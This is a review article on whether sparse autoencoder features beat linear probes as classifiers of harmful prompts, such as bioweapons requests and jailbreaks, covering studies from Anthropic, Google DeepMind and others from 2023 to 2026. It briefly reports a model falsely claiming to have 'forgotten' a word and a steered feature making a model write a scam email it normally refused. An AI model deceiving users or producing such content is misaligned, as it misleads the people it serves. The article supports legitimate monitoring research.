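# Sparse autoencoder features as classifiers: Anthropic's October 2024 test and the demand that interpretability beat simple baselines

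## Before October 2024: what sparse autoencoder features were expected to do

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output. Since 2023 one of their main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that converts a language model's internal state into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is called a feature. Ideally a feature is active (nonzero) only when one recognisable concept is present, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in computer code.

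In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested sparse autoencoder features on the practical task of identifying prompts about biological weapons, and compared them with a plain statistical classifier. Other groups repeated the comparison in 2025 with more data, and researchers began to argue over whether an interpretability method should have to beat simple alternatives. Before these tests, researchers had hopes about what features would be good for but few ways to check them.

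### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are called activations. SAE researchers usually take them from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes as input and adds to.

Single numbers inside a model rarely mean anything on their own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or mix of neurons. The directions overlap a little, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis is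 right, researchers should look for a list of directions longer than the activation vector, with only a few in use for any token. Recovering 4,096 numbers from a vector of 512 is normally impossible, but it becomes possible when nearly all of the 4,096 are zero.

An SAE is a fairly cheap way of finding such a list. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature values f:

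f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc holds the weights for one feature. Multiplying the row by x gives a score, b_enc shifts the score up or down, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero, so a feature with a low score is simply off. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

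||x − x̂||² + λ||f||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, so it penalises lost information. The second is a constant λ times the sum of all the feature values, so it penalises feature activity. Suppose one setting rebuilds x with a single feature at 3, and another rebuilds it equally well with three features at 2 each. The penalties are 3λ and 6λ, so training favours the first. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

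The SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer features by shrinking all its feature values and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every column at length one. The penalty also pushes the values of active features towards zero even when they should be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) eliminated this effect by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature values for each token.

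None of this requires labels. Researchers find out what a feature means afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

### Linear probes, and how to score a classifier

With a linear probe the order is reversed. The researcher first decides what to look for, collects and labels examples with and without it, and fits a logistic regression to their activations:

p = σ(w·x + b)

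Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation vector, and w·x is the sum of the coordinates times their weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps its input to a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is high on the positive examples and low on the negative ones, so it requires labels. An SAE needs no labels because it is trained to reproduce its own input.

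Linear probing is older than the use of SAEs on language models. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a way to study the middle layers of a network, and reported that linear classifiers separated the classes increasingly well at deeper layers. By the time Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, it was a prominent way to analyse language models and had known weaknesses. One is that a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information a classifier can read, which the model itself may not use. This is a serious problem for researchers trying to understand the model, but matters much less when the probe is only used for detection.

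Activation vectors can have thousands of coordinates, while the researcher may have only a few hundred labelled prompts, so many choices of w fit the training examples perfectly, some by relying on accidental patterns in the data. Regularisation counters this by adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss. L2 regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, which keeps all of them small. L1 regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which tends to push many weights to exactly zero and leaves a classifier that depends on few inputs. The SAE applies the same kind of penalty to its feature values.

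A researcher can also combine the two methods by training an SAE without labels and then fitting a logistic regression to the features f instead of the activations x. This gives a feature classifier. The SAE computes its features from x, so they contain no information about the prompt that x lacks. Because x̂ is a weighted sum of features, a classifier with access to all the features can imitate any linear probe on x̂, but it may lose information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Any advantage for features would have to come from how they arrange the information. The ReLU gives each feature a threshold, which a linear probe does not have. And if one feature already represents the right concept, a handful of labelled examples might be enough to find it, whereas a probe has to learn a direction from scratch.

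A probe outputs a number for each prompt, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", lets researchers compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a classifier gives two harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless prompts 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.0. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, a classifier can have a high AUC and still do badly at the very low false-alarm rates that a working monitor would need.

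### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In an October 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues described SAEs they had trained on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers looked most closely at one with 4,096. Some of its features were very specific. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

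The same feature missed some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature activated instead. Larger SAEs split concepts further. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while an SAE with 4,096 had three. Because a concept could be spread over several features, there was reason to be careful about using any one of them as a detector. Even so, Bricken and colleagues already listed monitoring a network for a particular feature among the uses they hoped for.

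In May 2024 the same team moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's mid-sized model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

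Many of the other features were abstract. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery, security holes in code and the development of biological weapons. The researchers could also turn features up. When they set the scam-email feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote a kind of scam email it ordinarily refused to write. Unlike a probe's accuracy alone, this result is evidence that features play some part in how the model produces its output.

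Templeton and colleagues wrote that features might one day let people know reliably whether a model was lying, or detect when it was helping with bioweapons and stop it. They said they had not yet shown this. They called their features "plausibly" useful for safety and left it to later work to establish whether they were.

They also asked whether linear probes could have done as well, and gave two reasons to prefer features. First, training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it happens once and yields millions of features, and one or a few prompts are typically enough to find the relevant one. A probe may need a new dataset for every concept. Second, SAE training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so it can reveal ones that researchers hadn't thought of. When the model falsely claimed to have "forgotten" a word at the user's request, they noticed an active feature for inner conflict,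 which they doubted they would have thought to build a probe for.

They supported this with a small experiment. For several concepts, they took the positive and negative examples that had led them to a feature, subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones, and used the resulting direction as a probe. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most. In most cases, adding the direction to the model's activations also failed to change its behaviour as intended, even where the feature had succeeded. But the probes were built from only a few examples, and subtraction is a cruder method than fitting a logistic regression. The experiment also compared only readability and control over the model, not how well each method told positive examples from negative ones. The team left open whether features had "a compelling advantage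 in practice".

In the blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside reader doubted that features would make good alarms. Researchers name features after their strongest examples, but most of a feature's activity is weaker and often about something else. The author estimated roughly from Anthropic's graph that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is clearly about the bridge in less than 10% of the cases where it is active. The author also argued that an alarm tied to the code-error feature would go off far too often, and that raising the threshold would let real errors through. The post counted 22 safety-related features from the 1-million-feature SAE and found counterparts for only 7 in Anthropic's list for the 34-million-feature SAE. This count is weak evidence because the published list may well have been incomplete, as the author accepted in the discussion under the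 post. The threshold problem is harder to dismiss, and only a test on labelled data could show how much it matters.

### Judging features without a right answer

No such test was part of the usual routine. Bricken and colleagues judged their SAEs by inspecting features, counting how many were in use and how often, measuring the reconstruction error, and running trials on toy models. They knew the true features in advance only for the toy models. Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model "really" contains, and the team described itself as "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

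Its most careful check was a blind test. One of the authors rated features and neurons on how well a single explanation fitted their activity, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even form a guess. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Features were therefore much easier to read than neurons, but the test did not show whether they were more useful than a probe.

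The numerical measures were also imperfect. The SAE's loss is designed to encourage low reconstruction error and high sparsity, but Templeton and colleagues called it only a proxy for interpretability. Gao and colleagues gave the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, which could assign one to every possible activation vector. It could then reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active feature without explaining anything.

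By August 2024 Anthropic was trying to measure how interpretable features were, though its researchers noted that interpretability "remains a nebulous concept". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two tests in which Claude looks at the text that most activates a feature and then makes a prediction. In one, Claude has to say which of two nearly identical sentences activated the feature. In the other, it sees the top examples for two features and has to say which feature a new piece of text is more likely to activate. To decide which scores to trust, the researchers checked which ones improved as the SAE's loss improved, because in their earlier experience a lower loss had meant better features. This was a sensible way to weed out noisy measures, but it assumed that loss was a good proxy for feature quality, which was itself in doubt.

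OpenAI's paper, published in June 2024, went further towards measuring features by a task. Gao and colleagues argued that the end goal of an SAE was to find features useful for applications, and one of their four quality measures used labelled data. They gathered 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on matters such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each feature, p = σ(w z_i + b), where z_i is the score of feature i before the SAE switches off weak features. They kept the result for the feature that predicted the labels best. They reasoned that a good SAE should have one feature that nearly matches a concept people already know to be there.

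Scores on this measure improved over the course of training, although the SAE was trained without labels. The best single features also did substantially better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream. Single coordinates are a weak baseline, however. If concepts are directions that span many coordinates, no single coordinate should be expected to capture one, whereas an ordinary linear probe uses all of them together. The comparison showed that SAEs concentrate information that is spread across the raw coordinates, but not that someone who needed a classifier should train an SAE.

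Gao and colleagues acknowledged a "major limitation" of the measure, which is that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. An SAE that divided up the world sensibly but matched none of the 61 labels would score badly. The researchers also found the measure noisy and said that the applications themselves still needed study.

That left open whether SAE features help with a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging dangerous prompts, when the alternative is a linear probe trained on the same examples.

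## October 2024: Anthropic tests features as classifiers of bioweapons prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and six colleagues at Anthropic reported a test of this kind in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. (SAEs are a form of dictionary learning.) They trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, some using features and others using the activations themselves, which they called raw activations. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague presents in a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper. They published most results as bar charts and described the differences only in words, so there are few exact figures.

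Anthropic's team started from the view that many of the benefits people had predicted for features, including better classifiers, had yet to appear. Developers can already reduce harmful answers by training a model further or by giving it standing instructions, known as a system prompt. The team hoped that a classifier using the model's internal state would fail on different prompts from these defences, so that developers could use it alongside them.

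### The data and the two classifiers

The team trained its classifiers on synthetic (artificially generated) prompts and tested them on five synthetic datasets, numbered 1 to 5, and one called "human". Set 1 came from the same distribution as the training prompts, and set 3 was a translated and encoded version of set 2. The name "human" suggests that people wrote the prompts in that set, which would make it the closest to what a working monitor receives.

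The main classifiers were logistic regressions that used the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The researchers applied L1 regularisation to the feature classifiers and L2 regularisation to the raw-activation classifiers. L1 pushes most weights to zero, which makes sense for features because only a few out of a million should matter for bioweapons. L2 suits raw activations, where a concept usually extends over many coordinates. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by testing several on held-out prompts from set 1, so they tuned both classifiers to synthetic prompts rather than human ones.

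The team ran the comparison on two language models. One was a small 18-layer model that Anthropic had recently used to study how models continue sequences such as the days of the week. The other was Claude 3 Sonnet, with an SAE of about 1 million features. The Sonnet comparison left out set 1, so the team tuned on set 2 instead, which probably makes both classifiers' Sonnet scores on set 2 slightly too high.

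### Three choices that changed the results

Some of the variation in performance came from formatting. Developers often train chat models on transcripts in which the tags "Human" and "Assistant" mark who is speaking. A feature classifier depends on the language model's training data, the SAE's training data and the labelled prompts. Bricken and colleagues found that all three had to agree on whether to use the tags. Adding tags to the labelled prompts improved the feature classifier, and the researchers noted that consistent tags also mattered for raw activations.

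The SAE's training data mattered as well. In September 2024, four of the same researchers had reported in one of Anthropic's regular research updates that even the largest Sonnet SAE, with 34 million features, contained few features specific to bioweapons. The most relevant ones concerned supplies for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers therefore mixed synthetic text about bioweapons into the SAE's training data, after which the feature that best predicted harmful prompts was specifically about bioweapons. They suspected that learning every feature in a layer might take more computing power than developers could then use even to train language models, so steering the SAE towards an important topic was a practical compromise.

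In the October test, this extra biology data improved the feature classifier on every set except the human one. But using it weakened Templeton and colleagues' argument for features, that developers could train one SAE and then use it for any concept. The researchers had to know the topic in advance and collect text about it, much as they would for a probe, although the SAE did not need labels for this text.

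The remaining choice was how to turn a whole prompt into one classifier input. Each token in a prompt has its own activations and features, and a last-token classifier uses only those at the final token. This can work because a language model computes each token's activations from that token and all the tokens before it, so the final activations may summarise the prompt. They may also omit information that the model computed earlier and no longer uses.

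Max-pooling uses the entire prompt. For each feature i, it takes the largest value over all tokens t:

z_i = max_t f_i(x_t)

If a feature has the values 0, 4, 0 and 1 on a four-token prompt, a last-token classifier receives 1 and a max-pooled classifier receives 4. The pooled value gives the feature's peak activation, but not where the peak occurred or on how many tokens the feature was active.

Max-pooling is harder to interpret for raw activations. If two tokens had the two-coordinate activations (2, −1) and (−1, 2), max-pooling would give (2, 2), a combination that occurred at neither token. Single coordinates also rarely mean anything by themselves, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) later objected for this reason that max-pooled activations were a weak baseline. However, the October comparison also included last-token classifiers for both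 features and raw activations, so the features were also compared with an ordinary probe.

### Results on synthetic and human prompts

On the 18-layer model, max-pooled features performed about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or perhaps slightly better. On Sonnet, they did best, beating raw activations on every synthetic set, which features did not do without max-pooling.

The results differed on the human set, where last-token classifiers did better than max-pooled ones on the 18-layer model, and raw activations slightly outperformed features on Sonnet. If the human set does resemble real use most closely, the Sonnet result is the least encouraging one for features, though it comes from a single dataset.

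The researchers did not know why the human set was different, but they offered two guesses. The first was that the classifier overfit. Max-pooling gives it roughly 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token alone, for example about 30,000 instead of 300. Some of these will match the labels of the synthetic training prompts by chance, and the classifier may rely on them. The second was that the synthetic data contained spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with harm.

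Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later suggested that max-pooling had helped Anthropic's classifier pick up evidence scattered through a prompt. On their own task of detecting harmful intent, max-pooling did only slightly better than reading one fixed token near the end, perhaps because the model had already gathered the relevant information there.

Bricken and colleagues pointed out that both methods throw away information. They suggested that a classifier might do better with both features and raw activations if it learned which tokens to weight depending on the context, but they did not try this.

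### What the SAE failed to reconstruct

To find out whether the feature classifier suffered from what the SAE had lost, the researchers used the reconstruction error, the true activation vector minus the rebuilt one:

e = x − x̂

They first trained a separate logistic regression on the error e alone, with L2 regularisation, to produce a probability of harm for each prompt. They then added that probability to the list of features and trained the usual L1 classifier on the longer list. Where features alone had done worse than raw activations, as in a last-token test on Sonnet, the addition closed the gap. The error evidently contained information that the feature classifier had been missing.

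More surprisingly, the SAE's reconstruction error alone classified prompts about as well as the features or the raw activations did. If the SAE had captured everything relevant to bioweapons, one might expect the error to be useless for this task.

The team did not investigate further, but suggested the cause could be shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make feature values too small. Suppose an activation vector contains a feature's direction at strength 5, but the SAE gives the feature a value of only 4. The missing unit of that direction stays in the error. The error would then contain a weak copy of every active feature, which a logistic regression can still detect by giving it a larger weight.

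There is good evidence that shrinkage happens. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces it to the SAE's loss, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures it directly in an SAE with an L1 penalty. Keeping the same features active and refitting only their values closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average.

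This does not prove that shrinkage explains the bioweapons result, because concepts that the SAE never learned would also remain in the error, and at full strength. Sonnet's SAEs had earlier been short of bioweapons features, which makes this plausible, although the added biology data should have reduced the problem. Missing concepts would limit how good a feature classifier could get, whereas faint copies of known features in the error would do it little harm.

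### A shortcut in the training data

The researchers also wanted to know whether features would make a classifier easier to understand, so they read the prompts that activated the features with the largest weights.

In classifiers trained on synthetic data, one feature often had a large negative weight, so its presence made the classifier more likely to call a prompt harmless. The feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as the length or typeface of a text. Formatting has no obvious bearing on whether a request is dangerous, but the feature was active in 10 to 15% of the examples in synthetic sets 1 to 3, and a strong majority of those examples were harmless. The classifier had correctly learned a pattern in its training data that was a poor guide to harm in general.

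The team then set the feature's values to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on synthetic sets 1 to 3 but not on sets 4 and 5, and the effect on the human set was neutral. A feature that measured harm should have helped on human prompts too. This one seems to have raised scores mainly where the test data shared a flaw with the training data, so the good results on the first three sets came partly from that flaw.

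The researchers used the finding to correctly predict errors in both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier, so the raw-activation classifier had learned the shortcut too. Its weights did not show this clearly, and predictions based on the raw coordinates with the largest weights were much less successful.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that features were particularly good for finding spurious correlations in labelled text. They thought the next best option was probably to inspect the model's neurons, which are less specific and harder to interpret. Older methods based on counting words are easy to read but miss abstract patterns. Finding spurious correlations is the most distinctive benefit in the October results because it does not depend on features being more accurate than other classifiers. Someone could use an SAE to clean a dataset and then train an ordinary probe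 on it. Raw coordinates were an easy comparison, though, since nobody expects single coordinates to be readable.

The team also tried decision trees, which are easier to follow than a weighted sum of many features. A decision tree classifies a prompt through a series of yes-or-no tests, each checking whether one input value exceeds a threshold. The researchers used held-out prompts from set 1 to choose a depth of five, so each prompt goes through at most five tests.

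These trees performed worse than logistic regression. Trees built on features beat those built on raw activations, as one would expect if individual features have clear meanings and individual coordinates do not. The team showed a simplified tree with just three features, each on a recognisable subject related to dangerous pathogens. Its thresholds were close to zero, so each split in effect tested whether a feature was active at all. A person can check such a classifier in a minute or so, and the researchers thought it could be a good option where being easy to understand matters more than performance.

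### Translated and encoded prompts

Features showed their clearest numerical advantage in an out-of-distribution test, in which the test data differ in kind from the training data. The team made synthetic set 3 by converting set 2 into several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64. For this test, it used an SAE trained on a mix with 90% biology data.

The feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 on set 3, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. This means that, when comparing a harmful prompt with a harmless one, the feature classifier ranked them in the wrong order about 4 times in 100, and the raw-activation classifier about 10 times. The gap was larger than on set 2, which contained the same prompts in their original form.

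The researchers also gave an example of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia. When they rewrote the question in text-message shorthand, the raw-activation classifier's classification changed, while the feature classifier still classified it as harmless. They took these results as evidence that feature classifiers may generalise better to other input formats.

Classifiers that use features might plausibly transfer across languages better than probes do. Templeton and colleagues had already found features in Sonnet that responded to the same concept in several languages, so a classifier that learns to rely on such a feature from English examples should work in Korean with no further training. A probe trained on the same examples may learn a direction that includes elements specific to English.

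Translation changed the form of the prompts but not the requests, however, so the test did not measure how either classifier would handle a new kind of harmful request. The academic-formatting shortcut also still worked after translation. The feature behind it was active in 10 to 15% of set 3, again mostly on harmless examples, and removing it lowered performance there. Part of the advantage may have come from recognising academic formatting in Korean as well as in English. Removing the shortcut from the data before comparing the classifiers would have made the test of generalisation fairer.

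### The cost of using features

Features also make a classifier more complicated to build and run. A probe computes a single weighted sum, while the Sonnet SAE's encoder computes about a million sums of the same length for every token. A classifier that uses only a few features could skip most of these sums, but someone would still have to train the SAE, choose its training data and keep the formatting consistent throughout.

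Bricken and colleagues considered features competitive for this application and saw advantages in a few situations, but warned that using them "introduces significant complexity". They called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when a classifier's performance matters more than the specific benefits of features. Their conclusions were about this application, and they did not propose that interpretability methods in general should have to beat a probe.

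## From 2025: repeat tests with more datasets and stronger baselines

The October test covered a single topic, and outsiders did not have the data to rerun it. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues released a much broader comparison, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They expected features to help most in difficult conditions, such as when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

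### A test across 113 datasets

The researchers collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. In one, a probe has to tell whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page, and in another, whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for it. Most of their probes used only the final token.

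To build an SAE probe, they compared each feature's average value on positive and negative training prompts, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

Anyone who tries many SAEs on many datasets will find some where SAE features beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure called the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods available to a practitioner, who picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) and then measures its AUC on the test data. The researchers did this once with only the baselines in the quiver and once with SAE probes added. The change in test AUC shows how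 much adding SAE probes helps the practitioner, and it can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and an SAE probe scores 0.92, but on the test data they score 0.89 and 0.88. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe, and the test AUC would be 0.01 lower than with logistic regression.

With plenty of training data and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUC. The researchers acknowledged that adding several SAE probes at once gives them more chances to score well in validation by luck. But the baselines also did better when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

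The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. With very little data, the selection procedure often chose SAE probes, but only because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. They repeated these tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and got the same overall result, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets. SAE designs published up to December 2024 did slightly better than the original one, but the trend was not statistically significant.

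Other researchers have since adopted the 113 datasets as a benchmark. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses them to compare a new way of finding concepts with six kinds of SAE.

### A feature that worked only in English

The fourth hard condition was covariate shift, in which the test prompts differ in form from the training prompts. The researchers used eight datasets with altered test prompts, some translated and others with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Here too, logistic regression on raw activations generally performed better than an SAE probe.

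One of these tasks was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French. Someone who read the automatically generated description, that the feature responded to mentions of living rooms, would not have expected it to miss the French phrase.

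Anthropic's feature classifier, by contrast, had beaten the raw-activation classifier on translated and encoded prompts. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's classifier could use many features, from an SAE trained mostly on biology text, and bioweapons are a broader subject than one two-word phrase. The "living room" case shows that not every feature works across languages as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does, so a monitor's developers would have to test it in each language they care about.

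Shortcuts in the training data explained little of the drop in AUC. When the researchers removed features that looked irrelevant to the task, AUC on the altered prompts rose by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen.

### Reading tokens before pooling them

Kantamneni and colleagues offered two explanations for why features had looked better in Anthropic's report. Bioweapons prompts might be one of the rare datasets that suit features, or the max-pooled raw activations might have been too weak a baseline.

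Max-pooling raw activations can discard information a classifier needs. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the concept is x₁ − x₂. Prompt A has the tokens (3, 0) and (0, 3), while prompt B has (3, 3) and (0, 0). Taking the largest value of each coordinate gives (3, 3) for both prompts, so no classifier can then tell them apart. If the classifier instead computes x₁ − x₂ at each token and then takes the largest result, prompt A scores 3 and prompt B scores 0. Max-pooling suits SAE features because the encoder has already combined the coordinates at each token.

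A fairer baseline would also read each token before combining them. The researchers built one, which they called an attention-pooled probe:

score = softmax_t(X_t·q) · (X·v)

Row X_t of X holds the activations for token t. The vector v works like an ordinary linear probe and gives each token a reading. The vector q scores how much each reading should count, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted average of the readings, and training adjusts both q and v. If both vectors are (1, −1) in the example, the tokens of prompt A have readings of 3 and −3 and weights of about 0.998 and 0.002, so the prompt scores about 2.99. Prompt B scores 0.

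The researchers compared pooling methods on a random selection of 60 datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the features raised this to 19.6% against baselines that still used only the last token. Adding attention-pooled probes to the baselines lowered the figure to 8.7%.

More than half of the apparent advantage of max-pooled features therefore depended on the choice of baseline. However, the drop amounts to fewer than ten datasets, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Kantamneni and colleagues also did not have Anthropic's data, so they could not check whether an attention-pooled probe would have outperformed the features there. Attention pooling might also have helped the features, as Bricken and colleagues had suggested. The weak baseline might explain the October results, but it does not refute them.

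### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test much closer to Anthropic's. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to recognise when a user wanted help with something harmful, and tested them out of distribution, on prompts from other datasets. These included jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) that had not appeared in training, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous-sounding text.

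The researchers had expected a probe with few features to do best on the new prompts, because it would be less able to learn misleading details. Instead, an ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it transferred less well to the out-of-distribution set.

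The team suspected that its SAEs lacked features specific to conversations because they had been trained on documents rather than chats. Further training on chats closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. The SAE also lost some information when it rebuilt the activations. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations had an AUC about 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower out of distribution.

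The baseline scored 0.999, so this task could show that features were worse but hardly that they were better. The study was also not fully independent of the one on 113 datasets. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both teams used versions of Gemma-2-9B with SAEs from the same family.

Plain probes are not always this robust. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data but at least 15 percentage points less accurate on data from other sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. A linear probe's AUC fell from 0.996 under the usual procedure to 0.912. That left plenty of room for improvement, but a classifier trained on SAE features did worse, at 0.838. Although the SAE classifier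 used an earlier layer, this probably does not explain the gap, because raw activations from the two layers worked about equally well.

### Why a few features might not be enough

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own feature. They saw several ways this could fail. Harmful intent might depend on too many things for a handful of features to capture, though a linear probe could still add them up. The SAE might have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or missed some altogether. It might also represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the relevant ones. The team guessed that the cause was a mixture of these.

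Later experiments support some of these explanations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated artificial activations from a known list of features, so every concept it tested was simple by design. Linear probes still detected the concepts better than the best SAE, with an F1 score of 0.974 against about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positive examples detected, and 1 is perfect.) An SAE can evidently miss or blur a concept even when the concept matches a single true feature.

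*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that part of the problem may be how an SAE computes its features. On eight text datasets, SAE features did no better than raw activations. A slower method did better than both. It solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector instead of passing the vector once through an encoder. If that result holds more widely, sparse features may be more useful for classification than those current SAEs produce.

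Other evidence suggests that SAEs represent misleading patterns well. Fomin retrained a classifier with each dataset left out in turn and looked for features whose weights shrank sharply or changed sign. Depending on the model, 28 to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind, useful only because a particular dataset was in the training data. Features also predicted which dataset a prompt came from more accurately than raw activations did (96.6% against 89%).

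### Finding flaws in datasets

Like Anthropic's team, Smith and colleagues found features useful for spotting shortcuts in their data. Early in their project, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that some harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They removed such differences before running the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

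Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries and then checked whether they had needed an SAE. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of about 0.82, because the AI-written passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran their ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also scored punctuation highest.

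This is a stronger baseline than the single coordinates in the October report, because the researchers treated the whole probe as one feature and read the text that activated it. But a probe is a single direction that may mix several shortcuts together, while an SAE can list them separately. In both 2025 studies, the researchers also noticed the problems through features first, and confirming a known flaw with a plain probe is easier than finding an unknown one.

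The other case was a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, yet it was often active on sentences labelled "grammatical". Many of these were actually ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label. This is plausibly because logistic regression had learned some of the labelling errors, whereas the feature had formed without any labels. The advantage did not appear in the researchers' general tests with random label noise.

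### Studies in which features did better

Results in two other studies from 2025 favoured features. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested them on safety tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic text, also with Gemma models. They added up each feature's values over all the tokens of a text, then set totals above 1 to 1 and all others to 0. A logistic regression on these values generally outperformed both a last-token probe and a classifier based on word counts. On toxic text in several languages, its F1 score was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the last-token probe. When the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages, the score fell by 15 to 20%.

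The features in this comparison came from the whole text and the activations from one token, so some of the features' advantage may have come from covering more of the text. The comparison had no attention-pooled probe to rule this out. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same conversion to ones and zeros to max-pooled features, it made their probes worse.

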